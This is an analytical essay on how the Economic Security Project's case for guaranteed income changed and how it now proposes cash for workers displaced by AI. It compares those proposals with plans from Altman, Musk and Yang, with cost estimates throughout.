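# The Economic Security Project's case for guaranteed income in the debate over AI and jobs

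## How the Economic Security Project moved from universal basic income to guaranteed income

The Economic Security Project (ESP) is a US advocacy organisation that campaigns for regular government cash payments to people with low or unstable incomes. Chris Hughes, a co-founder of Facebook, started it in December 2016 with Natalie Foster, an organiser who had been digital director of Barack Obama's Organizing for America, and Dorian Warren, a political scientist. ESP first focused on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, whatever their income and whether or not they work. Little more than a year later, Hughes was arguing for a narrower policy called guaranteed income, and ESP came to support it too. A guaranteed income is regular cash with no rules on how it is spent, and it usually goes only to people below an income limit or in a particular situation,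 such as raising young children.

The argument people most often hear for a UBI is the automation argument, that cash payments are necessary because machines or AI will eliminate many jobs. ESP's founders shared some of that worry at the start, then built a case that did not depend on it. In 2025 and 2026, ESP took up the problem of displaced workers again because of AI. These are people who lose a job or hours because a machine or an AI system now does the work. How much a cash policy would help them depends on who qualifies and whether recipients have to work, and ESP's leaders changed their minds about both.

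### Automation at the launch

ESP promised $10 million over two years for projects on how to design, fund and win support for a basic income. The Economic Security Project (2016) named the first six recipients, who shared a little over half a million dollars. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, would model the effects of cash stipends on the whole economy, the libertarian Niskanen Center would compare ways of paying them, and the charity GiveDirectly would draw lessons for the US from a long experiment in Kenya. Other grants went to a campaign against cuts to the yearly dividend that Alaska pays its residents from an oil fund, a study of carbon fees as a source of funding, and organisers working on the existing safety net, but none of the six was for research on how many jobs machines would take.

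The Basic Income Earth Network (BIEN) reported that Warren hoped for a universal program, with a guaranteed basic income for "every man, woman, and child", and that the method was still to be worked out.

More than 100 people signed the Economic Security Project's *Statement of Belief, Signed by 100+ Leaders* (2016). They included Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator and now head of OpenAI; Andy Stern, a former president of the Service Employees International Union; Alicia Garza, a co-founder of Black Lives Matter; and several libertarians. The signers wrote that automation, globalisation and financialisation were changing the nature of work, and they committed themselves to research on "recurring, unconditional cash stipends". They did not forecast mass unemployment, and they wrote at least as much about poverty in a rich country and a stagnating middle class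 as about automation.

A much more alarmed post appeared on ESP's site the same week (Economic Security Project, 2016). Its writer is Andy Stern, since he calls *Raising the Floor* "my book". Stern opened with a warning from the governor of the Bank of England that machines could automate 15 million British jobs. He then cited Amazon's plans for a shop without cashiers and a Ball State University report that attributed 88% of the loss of manufacturing to automation and only 12% to trade. He wanted a UBI in place "if a tsunami of technological change comes ashore", so even here the UBI is a form of insurance. Stern also cited signs of present hardship, such as the finding that nearly half of Americans could not meet a $400 emergency without borrowing or selling something.

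Hughes's case started with existing economic hardship. In the Economic Security Project's *The time has come to design, develop, and organize* (2016), an essay that PBS SoCal's *Facebook Co-Founder, Chris Hughes, and Labor Expert Natalie Foster* attributes to him, he wrote that median household incomes had not moved in decades while the prices of health care, education and housing had soared. He mentioned automation, but wrote that there was no need to wait for "the onslaught of artificial intelligence" before acting. He told the reporter Coren more bluntly, in *Would a universal basic income fix US economic inequality?* (2016), that the cause of the crisis was "less relevant than the reality that the economy is broken today".

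*Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes has a $2.5 trillion plan* (Wartzman, 2019) describes how the founders had come to the idea in different ways. Hughes had donated to GiveDirectly and sat on its board. Warren had long thought about Martin Luther King's call for a guaranteed income as a means to racial and social justice. Only Foster came to it through automation and AI, while looking for ways to cushion the workers they threatened. The automation argument gave the launch some of its urgency and probably many of its Silicon Valley signatures, but ESP could still make a case for the idea without it.

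### What a UBI and Hughes's plan would pay

Hughes published his own proposal in February 2018 in *Fair Shot: Rethinking Inequality and How We Earn*. ESP promoted the book, but BIEN (2018) took care to describe it as independent of the organisation. Stern, by then a senior fellow at ESP, still favoured a full UBI. Hughes's plan would pay $500 a month to each adult with a household income under $50,000 a year, provided that the adult is "working in some way" (quoted in Citizen's Income Trust's *Chris Hughes, Fair Shot*). Hughes added that he was not proposing a universal basic income.

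For comparison, the entrepreneur Andrew Yang ran for president in 2020 on a UBI of $1,000 a month for every American adult. Before any change in taxes, the yearly payments would be as follows.

| Recipient | Yang's UBI | Hughes's guaranteed income |
|---|---|---|
| Two adults, household income $45,000 | $24,000 | $12,000 if both count as working |
| Two adults, household income $200,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
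| One adult living alone who has just lost a job to a machine | $12,000 | $0 without other qualifying work; $6,000 with it |

Hughes meant the payment in *Fair Shot* to go to each adult, though some press accounts read as if each household would get only one. He told an audience at Chatham House, the London policy institute, that he disagreed with scholars who prefer to pay households, because an individual payment leaves each person free to decide how to live, including whether to leave a relationship. In WBUR's *Facebook Co-Founder Chris Hughes Is Making The Case*, he said the plan would raise the income of two minimum-wage workers by 40%. Two full-time jobs at the federal minimum of $7.25 an hour bring in about $30,000 a year, and 40% of that is $12,000, which equals two payments, one for each worker.

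The last row of the table depends on what counts as work. According to Business Insider's *Facebook cofounder Chris Hughes wants to give low-income Americans $500 a month*, the plan covers people in paid jobs, people who look after young children or an impaired ageing adult full time, and full-time college students. Elsewhere in the book, Hughes was also willing to count community service, religious service and art. He does not list looking for a job. A warehouse worker whose employer has replaced her with a machine would qualify if she enrolled in a degree course or cared for a parent, but apparently not if she spent her days applying for jobs. If eligibility followed the tax year, her earlier wages might still qualify her for the year of the layoff, but she would lose the money in her first full year without a job. If she lived with a partner who earned $60,000, she would get nothing even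 if she met the work requirement.

Universal basic income and guaranteed income differ less for high earners than they appear to. Elizabeth Rhodes, who was planning a basic income study for Y Combinator's research arm, pointed out in South Park Commons' *Universal Basic Income* that a government can send everyone the payment and recover it from high earners in tax. A couple on $200,000 might keep little of their $24,000. But a universal payment would move far more money through the Treasury. Paying some 250 million adults $12,000 each comes to $3 trillion a year, while Hughes put his own plan at $290 billion in *A Fair Shot for All* (2018). He would have paid for it with a 50% tax rate on income above $250,000.

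### Hughes's reasons, and the reasons others supplied

Seven months before the book came out, Hughes and Foster took questions at a televised town hall in Los Angeles. Someone asked whether the lazy and the wealthy should also get a basic income. According to BIEN, Foster said yes and argued that a programme for everyone is more politically resilient. Hughes suggested starting with a small payment, perhaps $200 a month for every adult between 18 and 64. His proposal still had no means test, so the change to guaranteed income came quickly.

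The first of several reasons Hughes gave for the change, as Michael Lewis recounts in a review for BIEN, was that the public had come to associate UBI too closely with automation, even though economists disagree about how many jobs machines will destroy. A policy that rests on a disputed forecast is easy to put off until the forecast comes true. At Chatham House, Hughes accepted part of the forecast: "Massive dislocation, yes, wholesale destruction, I'm sceptical of." At South Park Commons he complained that talk of the AI threat "obscures what's already happening in the economy", by which he meant that jobs had stopped providing stability. His example was a Starbucks worker who gets 20 hours one week and five the next, and so can't tell how much rent she can afford. An extra $500 a month would supplement her wages and be useful to her whatever happens with automation.

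Cost and politics also contributed to the shift. Big Think reports that Hughes dismissed UBI as "unaffordable" and as something most Americans did not want. In PJ Media's *Facebook Co-Founder* (2018), he describes audiences who could not see why government should give them money for nothing, but who warmed to the proposal when he started with the idea that people who take care of their family or community deserve care in return. The Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), a federal payment made through the tax system to people who work for low wages, offered an existing way to deliver the money. It was popular and already paid out about $70 billion a year. Hughes wanted to pay it monthly and extend it to carers and students.

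Another suggested motive was Hughes's experience with the magazine *The New Republic*, which he bought in 2012. He lost a great deal of money on it and fell out with most of its staff. Splinter's *Chris Hughes and the Myth of the Benevolent Billionaire* quotes him explaining the book's incremental approach by saying that he "went too far too fast" at the magazine. The reviewer for the Citizen's Income Trust, a British body that promotes basic income, went further, saying the magazine's failure was why ESP itself had gone quiet about UBI. That is a guess, and Hughes was only one of ESP's three founders. Warren gave Wartzman a simpler explanation, that a national UBI looked very far off and "we also wanted to change people's lives sooner rather than later".

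### The objection from basic income advocates

Lewis, who teaches social work at Hunter College in New York, had worked on basic income for years and had signed ESP's statement of belief. He accepted Hughes's doubts about the robots but disagreed with the conclusion Hughes drew from them. People argued for a basic income long before Silicon Valley took an interest, often without mentioning machines. An advocate who distrusts the automation argument can therefore still support a basic income on other grounds, whereas Hughes had changed the policy he supported.

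The work condition troubled Lewis most. He gave the example of the players at a public basketball court in Manhattan, whose pick-up games draw large crowds. They are not earning wages, studying or caring for anyone, yet they give a lot of people pleasure. If their playing counts as work, it is hard to say what would not, and the condition becomes a formality. If it doesn't, the state is telling people that only workers deserve security, in a country that feeds even its most violent prisoners. The Citizen's Income Trust's reviewer objected on more practical grounds, arguing that the country could easily afford a UBI at the level Hughes had in mind, provided the wealthy paid more in extra tax than they received, and that a UBI would spare officials from having to check whether anyone in the household was working.

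Hughes, whom Lewis thanked for comments on the review, said at a discussion held by the think tank New America that he was "not at all interested in work requirements", PJ Media reported. He thought they were being used cynically to throw people off benefits, and he wanted to widen the definition of work to include parents who look after their own children at home. He still thought the country might need a UBI in 2030 or 2040, and he told the Chatham House audience that if jobs did disappear wholesale, his guaranteed income would serve as a down payment on one.

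This is a better answer to the charge of bad faith than to Lewis's argument. A work condition either excludes nobody, and so only adds paperwork, or is likely to exclude workers between jobs, the people the automation argument is about. Hughes has a stronger case on politics. The Roosevelt Institute's *An Equal Playing Field* defends universal programmes by pointing out that Social Security, which pays retirees of every income level, is far more popular with Americans than the cash welfare programme for poor families. But Social Security also requires a work history, as the same paper concedes, so its popularity could come from either its universality or its work requirement. The EITC goes only to people on low and moderate incomes who work, and Congress has enlarged it more than once with votes from both parties.

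### Pilots, tax credits and *The Guarantee*

ESP's work split in two, and its largest campaign followed the book. By 2019, Wartzman reports, ESP wanted the EITC to reach 64 million households, two and a half times as many as before, at an extra cost of $2.5 trillion over ten years. It tried to rename the credit the "cost-of-living refund" and pressed for a monthly payment option. ESP counts Kamala Harris's LIFT the Middle Class Act and Rashida Tlaib's BOOST Act among the bills that took up its proposal. Wartzman found that a bill from Senator Cory Booker, which would have extended the credit to low-income students and people caring for a relative at home, matched ESP's blueprint most closely. A mother of three in Fresno told him that she liked the credit because "you've earned it". But tying the credit to earnings limits its use against job displacement, since the existing EITC pays nothing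 to people who had no earnings that year.

ESP's pilots, which paid cash to a chosen group for a limited time so that researchers could study the effects, had no work condition. In Stockton, California, ESP worked with the mayor, Michael Tubbs, to give 125 people $500 a month. In Jackson, Mississippi, it helped to fund $1,000 a month for Black mothers living in extreme poverty. Warren knew that some UBI supporters regarded the turn to tax credits as a betrayal. "We're not purists," he told Wartzman, but he and Foster insisted that ESP was still pursuing a basic income.

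Over the next few years the unconditional version gained ground. In the Aspen Institute's *The Guarantee* (2024), Foster counted 140 pilots around the country and four states that had passed laws to stop cities from spending public money on them. During the pandemic Congress briefly expanded the child tax credit into monthly cheques for parents, which Foster regards as a guaranteed income for families with young children. Its expiry was a reminder of the weakness she had pointed to in 2017. The University of Pennsylvania's *Guaranteed Income Primer for Funders* (2022), which ESP helped to produce, says that aiming cash at particular groups costs less but leaves fewer people with a reason to defend the programme.

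By the time Foster published her book *The Guarantee* in 2024, her position included neither the universality of the project's launch nor the work condition in Hughes's *Fair Shot*. Income was now one of seven things she wanted government to guarantee, along with housing, health care, family care, good work, college and an inheritance. She told the Aspen audience that limiting the cash by income or to parents was acceptable "as long as it is guaranteed with no strings attached each month", and called this one of the shifts she had made. She mentioned AI only in passing, for instance when she remarked that care work was safe from it.

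For a displaced worker this is a better offer than the one in *Fair Shot*. In Pitchfork Economics' *The Guarantee with Natalie Foster*, Foster described a monthly cheque that keeps coming whether the recipient loses her job or wins a promotion. A pilot can work this way because its organisers choose the recipients once and pay them until it ends. A permanent law with an income limit would have to stop paying anyone whose promotion took her above the limit. Foster had also spoken of an income floor, a level below which nobody the policy covers can fall, and her host, the investor Nick Hanauer, asked whether $10 a month would count as one. She replied that the sum was a policy decision and gave Stockton's $500 a month as an example. That is $6,000 a year, half of what Rhodes had given as the poverty line for one person.

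## The case the Economic Security Project makes for cash as AI spreads

When reporters began to ask Foster about AI, she still talked about an income floor. The New Republic's *The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love* (2025) is about technology executives who promise a UBI to the workers they hope to replace. As ESP's president, Foster told the magazine that cash was "a trampoline", a floor that people cannot fall through and can jump up from. She had in mind people "working hand to mouth" and the deep economic uncertainty that she expects to spread unless governments act.

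Cash can help people move to better jobs only if those jobs exist. A warehouse worker with an extra $500 a month can turn down a bad job and wait for a better one. But if AI has taken over most of the jobs she could do, the money does little more than keep her from becoming worse off. The magazine's reporter noted that American guaranteed-income pilot programs rarely pay more than about $1,000 a month, which is too little to replace a wage.

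Foster presented cash as only part of the answer. She said a few powerful companies were shaping AI with no regulation, and she called for "the policy needed to deal with these concentrated markets". ESP's advocacy arm co-sponsored SB 53, a 2025 California law on the companies that build the most advanced AI models, according to Politico's *Who Will Benefit From the AI Boom?* (2026). Foster thought the blueprints for cash programs already existed and only the political will was missing.

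### An income floor among other policies

In *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*, ESP staff member Becky Chao (2026) is more cautious about the blueprints. She presents her April brief as a set of ideas that need more analysis and experiment. She writes that some people expect AI to make work obsolete and others expect it to create new jobs, so governments should prepare for both. She cites an estimate from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers with high exposure to AI will struggle to find new work. But her case, like Hughes's in 2018, does not depend on a forecast.

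She has four suggestions for people whose jobs are at risk. The first is to get more people onto unemployment insurance, since only 26% of unemployed workers in 2022 had applied for it after leaving their last job. She would also separate health cover from employment, because most insured Americans under 65 get their cover through an employer and can lose it with their job. A four-day week might share out the remaining work, though she warns that employers could cut pay to match. Her last suggestion is an income floor for displaced workers. She gives it only two sentences, in which she says that direct cash could help people get through the shock and sets a condition.

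Cash, Chao writes, "shouldn't be used as a justification for labor displacement", and it should not replace workers' involvement in decisions about how AI is adopted and regulated. A company that plans to replace its call centre staff, for example, could point to the government cheque and say that nobody will be destitute, and a legislator could cite the same cheque as a reason not to consult the staff. Chao wants employers to disclose how they use AI to monitor people, and wants to ban practices such as facial recognition at work. These rules would give workers some protection while they are employed, but no say in whether the company replaces them.

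The first half of the condition is harder to enforce because it concerns what people say about the cash and doesn't affect who receives it. A levy on employers might do more. Under unemployment insurance, employers generally pay a higher tax rate when their former workers claim more benefits, so layoffs cost them money. Chao proposes no such charge for the income floor.

She does want to change the tax code more broadly. She cites the economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who found that US taxes favour spending on robots and software over spending on workers, and she mentions corporate and wealth taxes as possible remedies. She also raises the idea of an AI dividend, a payment to the public from the wealth AI creates. Some supporters see it as compensation for the data companies use to train their models. Much of the rest of the brief covers problems that have little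 to do with lost jobs, such as cloud companies that favour their own products, landlords who coordinate rents through an algorithm, and households whose electricity bills rise because of data centres.

The Economic Security Project (ESP) went further in its own name at the end of April. Its *Five places to start on the AI transition* (2026) lists "cash in the pockets of those experiencing labor market transition" among its "no-regret" ideas, meaning policies worth having however AI turns out. ESP promised to work on them in the following weeks and months, together with antitrust law and tax reform. The label fits the purpose of the cash, because even if AI displaces few people, those few still need help. But whether the country would regret the programme depends on its cost, and ESP gave no figure.

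### Cash as unpaid wages

A month later the Economic Security Project published *Recovering Wages and Wealth*, a memo by one of its fellows, Rayan Semery-Palumbo. He works with Andy Stern on protections for rideshare drivers who face competition from self-driving cars. His mother and her partner, Joe, worked at a call centre until 2024, when AI that they had helped to train replaced them. Joe had refused all three of the government's pandemic cheques because he saw them as handouts.

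His argument begins with what he calls deservingness. He writes that Americans judge almost every policy by whether people are getting what they deserve, so an advocate who ignores the question will lose. Cash does badly on this test when its supporters present it as help for people replaced by machines, because it then looks like a "payoff for becoming irrelevant", a small cheque for the losers while the owners of the technology keep the gains.

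In his account, programmes last when people feel they have earned them. General taxation would have been simpler and more progressive, but the designers of Social Security insisted on visible deductions from wages so that workers would regard the pension as theirs. The EITC has survived for decades because it rewards work. The pandemic's enlarged child tax credit lapsed, he argues, because its champions never told a strong enough story about work and family.

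He therefore wants to present cash as wages that people earned, through unpaid care as well as jobs, but never received. He calls the savings and homes that those wages might have bought "recovered wealth", and uses the idea to argue for grants of capital to the young. Cash would give workers the means to leave a bad employer, and presenting it as earned would help protect it, since "cash without the story is relief that can be quietly revoked". He concludes that targeted grants have better political prospects than universal ones, because they can be tied to a person's work, caregiving or change of job, while a payment to everybody "risks feeling like no reward at all".

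Hughes had made work part of the eligibility rules. Semery-Palumbo instead uses work to explain why people should receive cash, and says he is not proposing a new means test. This is better for a warehouse worker who has just lost her job to a machine, because her past work counts in her favour.

### What the $79 trillion measures

The memo's main evidence that workers are owed money comes from RAND, a research institute in California. Semery-Palumbo writes that policy choices have redirected $79 trillion from the bottom 90% of workers to the top 10% since 1975. That figure comes from comparing actual incomes with hypothetical ones.

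In *A New Approach to Measuring Income Inequality Over Recent Decades*, Price and Edwards (2021) took 1975 incomes at different points in the income distribution and calculated what they would have been in 2018 if they had kept pace with economic growth per person. They then compared the results with actual incomes. The figures below are for full-time workers aged 25 to 54, in 2018 dollars, and the gap is calculated from the other columns.

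| Position in the income ranking | Actual income, 1975 | Actual income, 2018 | Hypothetical income, 2018 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | $28,000 | $33,000 | $61,000 | $28,000 |
| Median | $42,000 | $50,000 | $92,000 | $42,000 |
| 75th percentile | $58,000 | $81,000 | $126,000 | $45,000 |
| 90th percentile | $77,000 | $133,000 | $168,000 | $35,000 |
| Average of the top 1% | $289,000 | $1,384,000 | $630,000 | None: $754,000 ahead |

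The total gap for everyone in the bottom 90% over all the years through 2018 was $47 trillion. In *Measuring the Income Gap from 1975 to 2023*, Price (2025) added five more years, bringing the total to $79 trillion, including $3.9 trillion for 2023 alone. Semery-Palumbo explains in a note that about $10 trillion of the increase comes from restating the older amounts in 2023 dollars.

This is good evidence that growth since 1975 has gone mostly to people at the top, but weaker evidence of a debt, because the comparison can't show that policy caused the gap or that an employer withheld the money from anybody's pay. RAND's *A $2.5 Trillion Question* (2020) explains that the incomes include interest, rent and dividends as well as wages, but leave out post-tax transfers. Nonprofit Quarterly's *The Cost of Inequality* cites the journalist Eric Levitz's points that the figures also exclude benefits,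 and that the economy would not have been the same size and shape if the money had gone to different people. For example, share and property prices would probably have been lower if ordinary households had received more income.

Semery-Palumbo divided each year's gap by the number of employed people in the bottom 90%. This gives about $27,000 per worker for 2023 and nearly $1 million over a full career. His example of a grant is $1,000 a month, or $12,000 a year, which is 44% of the claimed loss for one year, so the debt would still grow by $15,000 a year. He calls the cash a partial return and uses the $1,000 as an illustration, without proposing it as the right amount. Paying it to all of the roughly 145 million workers behind his average would cost about $1.7 trillion a year.

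### Who is owed, and how much

Semery-Palumbo considers the objection that if cash is repayment for underpaid work, the person who was paid least for the most valuable work should get the most. He replies that he is offering "a recognition frame, not a restitution formula". He argues that calculating each person's shortfall would lead back to means testing and set workers against one another, when his point is that nearly all of them were shortchanged. He adds that Social Security doesn't match its payments exactly to what each person deserves either.

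He is wise to avoid a formula, because a dollar-for-dollar repayment based on RAND's numbers would give more to the better paid. In the table, the worker on $81,000 has the largest dollar gap and the worker on $33,000 has the smallest of the four, though the gap is a much larger share of earnings for the lowest paid. Without a formula, however, the debt is no basis for deciding who should get a targeted grant. If nearly everyone was underpaid, nearly everyone has a claim, and a government that wants to pay only some of them needs another reason for choosing.

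For people who have not had a job, he widens the meaning of contribution to include the grandmother who holds a family together, the neighbour who watches a child during someone's shift, the student, the retired worker and the citizen who votes or organises. The number who contribute nothing then "shrinks to a vanishing point". As with Lewis's basketball players, the definition excludes almost nobody, so the case for cash comes close to a case for paying everyone.

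The argument still fits some people badly. A graduate who cannot find a first job because AI now does the entry-level work has lost future wages, but she has no past underpayment to recover. Someone too ill to work or to care for others may have an even weaker claim. Semery-Palumbo accepts that what people owe one another, apart from what they produce, is a larger question, and he calls his argument a bridge towards it. For now, the case for giving these people cash has to rest on the older argument from need.

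His praise of Alaska's dividend raises a different problem. He describes the programme, which has paid out since 1982, as among the most protected in the state, yet it is universal, which he says makes cash hard to defend. He explains that Alaskans know where the money comes from and believe they own it together. That is plausible, but if he is right, a clear claim to the money matters more than targeting. He adds that the same principle could hold for AI, since people's labour and knowledge made the technology possible, and this supports a dividend for everybody. Alaska's dividend has not been entirely safe, since one of ESP's first grants in 2016 paid for a campaign against cuts to it.

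### Cash at moments of transition

By August ESP had a more practical answer to the question of whom to pay. *Right on Time* (Hashash, Tellman and Semery-Palumbo, 2026) proposes paying people when their lives change: when they have a baby, lose a job, leave prison or foster care, fall ill, or lose a home in a disaster. Shafeka Hashash, ESP's director of cash initiatives, had already described guaranteed income as "cash in transitions" in the Kresge Foundation's *Making Cash Policy Stick*.

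Part of the argument is that bills often come due before the income to pay them arrives, and a short gap can cause lasting problems for a household without savings. For example, a worker might miss the rent after a layoff, lose the flat, and then have to look for work without an address. Better-off employees have savings and often severance pay, which Hashash and colleagues describe as a private form of transitional cash that reaches only a fraction of laid-off workers. A public payment would serve the same purpose for the rest.

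The authors also reviewed a decade of pilots and concluded that cash has its largest and most consistent effects during such transitions. They concluded this after several trials had found small or fading effects on savings, earnings or child development. After disappointing results from one of these, a trial with new mothers, the Economic Security Project said that cash could be powerful "at critical moments" but was "not a cure all". Identifying these moments after seeing the results carries some risk, because the list of transitions is long enough that most recipients will be in one.

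The political argument is stronger, and it departs from the May memo. Social Security pays people who have contributed. Unemployment insurance also requires that the worker has lost a job. Federal disaster aid requires only that a disaster has happened, and the public still accepts it. Hashash and colleagues infer that voters will support cash for people in a recognisable difficulty without first deciding what they have earned. Since nearly every American goes through at least one such difficulty, targeted programmes could in time win the broad support that Foster once expected for a universal one.

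The Economic Security Project would start with the transitions where the evidence and public support are strongest and add others as each programme succeeds. Much of the money would come from existing budgets for welfare, child protection, job training, student aid and disaster relief, which governments now spend with more restrictions. Using existing budgets is sensible for small groups, such as the 20,000 or so young people who leave foster care each year, but layoffs affect far more people. The project counts 21 million layoffs and firings a year, and the federal welfare grant to the states, about $16.5 billion, would come to less than $800 for each one.

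In twelve pages of argument, the Economic Security Project mentions AI only four times, in passing, saying that it is making forced job changes more common and harder to absorb. It mentions climate change just as briefly, usually in the next sentence. One endnote supports the claim about jobs by citing a study of young workers in occupations exposed to AI. The pilots described under job loss and work disruption enrolled young parents, low-income working families, people facing barriers to employment and students with children. None of the pilots selected people because they had lost jobs to AI.

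A layoff caused by AI may also last longer than the transitions the August plan is meant to cover. Under that plan, cash should not permanently replace wages, and one of its examples, a New Mexico programme for adults in job training, pays $1,000 a month for at most a year. Joe is 59 and has not had steady work in years. A year of payments would run out about two years before he could draw even a reduced Social Security pension. His partner, who is 62, has had no interviews for full-time work since the call centre replaced her. The August plan would help them move from one job to the next, but neither has found a new job yet. The May memo would give both of them a claim that does not end after a year or when they find work.

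### The terms ESP has left open

ESP now holds that AI is already pushing people out of work, that the eventual number is unknown, and that displaced workers should get cash along with better insurance and more protection from powerful companies. It has not said how large their income floor would be. Semery-Palumbo's illustration and the New Mexico programme both use $1,000 a month, but Chao doesn't specify an amount or a duration for the floor. Foster's monthly cheque was meant to continue in good times and bad, while a transition payment must eventually stop. ESP has not said which of the two a displaced worker would get.

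The money could come from new taxes on companies or wealth, or from existing budgets. An AI dividend is another possibility, but if it followed Alaska's model, it would pay the same amount to workers who had lost their jobs and workers who had kept them. It would have to be large to provide an income floor for those who had lost their jobs, and most of the spending would go to people who were still employed.

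The cost also depends on whether a worker has to prove that AI caused her layoff. American workers who lost jobs to imports had to prove the cause to get federal trade adjustment aid, and Chao cites the failures of past trade programmes as a reason to deliver help quickly. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be at least as hard, since a company can cut staff for several reasons at once. If all 6.1 million clerical and administrative workers in the Brookings estimate lost their jobs, paying each $12,000 would cost about $73 billion. Paying the same amount after every layoff or firing in a year, whatever the cause, would cost about $254 billion.

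## Technology leaders who want cash for a world with less work, and critics of that argument

Several technology leaders would pay everybody, which avoids having to prove who lost a job to AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX, and Andrew Yang expect AI to do much of the work people do now, but they disagree about what the public should get in return. Altman, who signed ESP's statement of belief in 2016, has since become less confident in regular cash payments and wants people to own part of what AI produces.

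### Altman's move from income to ownership

In January 2016 Altman wrote on Y Combinator's blog that the company wanted to fund a study of basic income, meaning enough unconditional money to live on. He was fairly confident that the country would adopt some version of it as technology eliminated traditional jobs and created a great deal of new wealth. His 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* proposed a way to pay for it. The government would tax large companies and private land at 2.5% of their value each year, with companies paying in shares, and divide the proceeds equally among adults. He estimated that each adult would get about $13,500 a year within a decade.

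His next idea, reported in Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, was to give everyone a slice of the computing power that runs a future AI model instead of cash. People could use, resell or donate their slice. "You own like part of the productivity," he said. Computing gets cheaper every year, so a fixed slice would lose value unless it kept growing. *On UBI, UBW, and UEW* (Rajan, 2026) quotes a later interview in which he told the podcaster Theo Von that he wanted people to have "an ownership share in whatever the AI creates".

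OpenAI made this a formal proposal in April 2026. Its 13-page blueprint would give every American an ownership interest in the gains from AI (Cabili, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, 2026). AI companies would supply part of the money for a national fund, which could invest in a range of long-term assets. According to To Vima, OpenAI also considers taxing automated labour and shifting from payroll taxes towards taxes on capital gains and company profits, because AI could shrink the wages that pay for Social Security. The blueprint also includes safety nets that switch on automatically (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). Altman called the document a starting point.

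Altman hasn't given up on cash altogether. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic in May that fixed payments alone would not be enough. Weeks quotes him saying that such a payment "does not get at what we're really going to need", and that he would prefer collective ownership, perhaps of computing power or shares.

The share donations under discussion would fund only small payments. Fortune (2026) describes a voluntary scheme in which AI companies would donate shares to the federal government, with industry estimates of between 1% and 5% of each company. According to Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, Altman was suggesting 5% for all the leading companies in July. If three companies worth $1 trillion each donated 5%, the fund would hold $150 billion, or $600 for each of some 250 million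 adults. If it paid out 4% of its value a year, each adult would receive $24 a year. Paying each adult $12,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund of $75 trillion.

Donated shares could add to an income floor for displaced workers but could not provide one. Altman would presumably reply that the shares will grow, since he told Von he wants people to hold something that compounds. But even if their value rose tenfold, the dividend would be only $240, and the people who lost their jobs early would have waited years for it.

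### Musk's high income and Yang's basic income

Musk also thinks a basic income is too little, but his answer is more cash. He has talked of a "universal high income" since at least 2023, when he used the phrase in a conversation with Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister (Hilotin, 2026, *Elon Musk*). In April 2026 he posted, without giving an amount, that cheques from the federal government were "the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI".

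Large cheques for everyone could push up prices. *Musks radikala AI-plan får stöd av kryptoförespråkare* (Colliander, 2026) reports Musk's response that AI and robots will increase production so much that prices are more likely to fall, and that handing out money is the remedy. It also reports that economists have panned the idea. Falling prices are more plausible for goods that robots can make in any quantity than for flats near a city centre, where landlords could raise the rent once every tenant had a bigger cheque. A worker laid off this year also needs the money before the extra production arrives.

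Musk's most recent account of jobs is calmer. At the White House on 29 September, he said that an "age of abundance" was the most likely result and promised everyone better medical care than he gets himself. Stanciuc (2026), in *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*, reports that a journalist called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, citing the buildings full of people who once calculated bank interest by hand. Yet Knight quotes him predicting that work will be optional in less than 20 years, and perhaps in ten. Both can be true if jobs change first and become optional later. In that case, the hard years for displaced workers come first, before there is any abundance to share.

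Yang makes much the same point about politics. He said on Moonshots with Peter Diamandis (2026) that he couldn't see a high income arriving without a major political realignment, and that a basic income would probably have to come first. He expected "rampant social unrest" if the country didn't act quickly.

Yang argues in *Tax the Bots* that governments tax things they want less of, so the US should stop taxing labour and start taxing AI. He adopts a suggestion from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for a "token tax" of 3% of revenue. Tokens are the small units of text that AI models process and companies charge for. Yang writes that the tax could raise billions very quickly and help fund a UBI.

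A 3% tax on a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would raise $1.5 billion, or $6 per adult. *Ex-presidential candidate Andrew Yang says it's time to 'stop taxing labor'* (Angelo, 2026) reports that income tax on individuals raised $2.6 trillion in 2025. Replacing it with a 3% tax would require AI revenue of about $87 trillion, nearly three times the size of the US economy. Yang's two aims are also in tension, because a tax that persuades companies to keep their workers and buy less AI brings in less money for a UBI. In August, he put forward a new figure of $15,000 for families, according to Scripps News' *Andrew Yang proposes $15K for families as AI transforms US economy* (2026).

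### How these plans compare with ESP's

| | ESP | Altman and OpenAI | Musk | Yang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss expected | Some already; eventual number unknown | Enough to threaten the wages that fund Social Security | Work optional within about 20 years | Heavy, and soon |
| Who gets paid | People with low or unstable incomes, including displaced workers | Every American | Everyone | Every adult in his 2020 plan; families in August 2026 |
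| How much | Not settled; $1,000 a month as an illustration | Whatever the fund earns | "High", with no figure | $1,000 a month in 2020; $15,000 for families in 2026 |
| Who funds it | New taxes on companies or wealth, or existing budgets | AI companies' shares, and possibly taxes on automated labour | Federal government | A tax on AI |
| Power of AI companies | A central problem, which needs regulation and antitrust law | A risk of concentrated wealth, which shared ownership would reduce | No part of his case for the cheques | A political obstacle, because of the industry's lobbying |

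The universal plans would reach some people whom ESP's arguments fit badly, such as the graduate who can't find a first job.

ESP and OpenAI disagree most about corporate power. Futurism notes the warning in OpenAI's blueprint that AI could concentrate wealth in a few companies, but reads the document as a powerful company's argument for letting the richest do as they like. A 5% stake would give the public some of the profit but very little control. It would also give the government a financial reason to avoid strict rules or heavy taxes on the companies, since these would lower the value of its shares. ESP wants governments to limit what the companies can do, whether or not the public owns part of them.

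Of the technology leaders, Amodei is the closest to ESP's position. In a passage that Knight quotes, he writes that if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale, long-term income support will probably be necessary "for a significant fraction of the labor force". He suggests taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Unlike Amodei, ESP would provide long-term income support without waiting to find out whether the fall in demand is permanent.

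### Yang against Hughes

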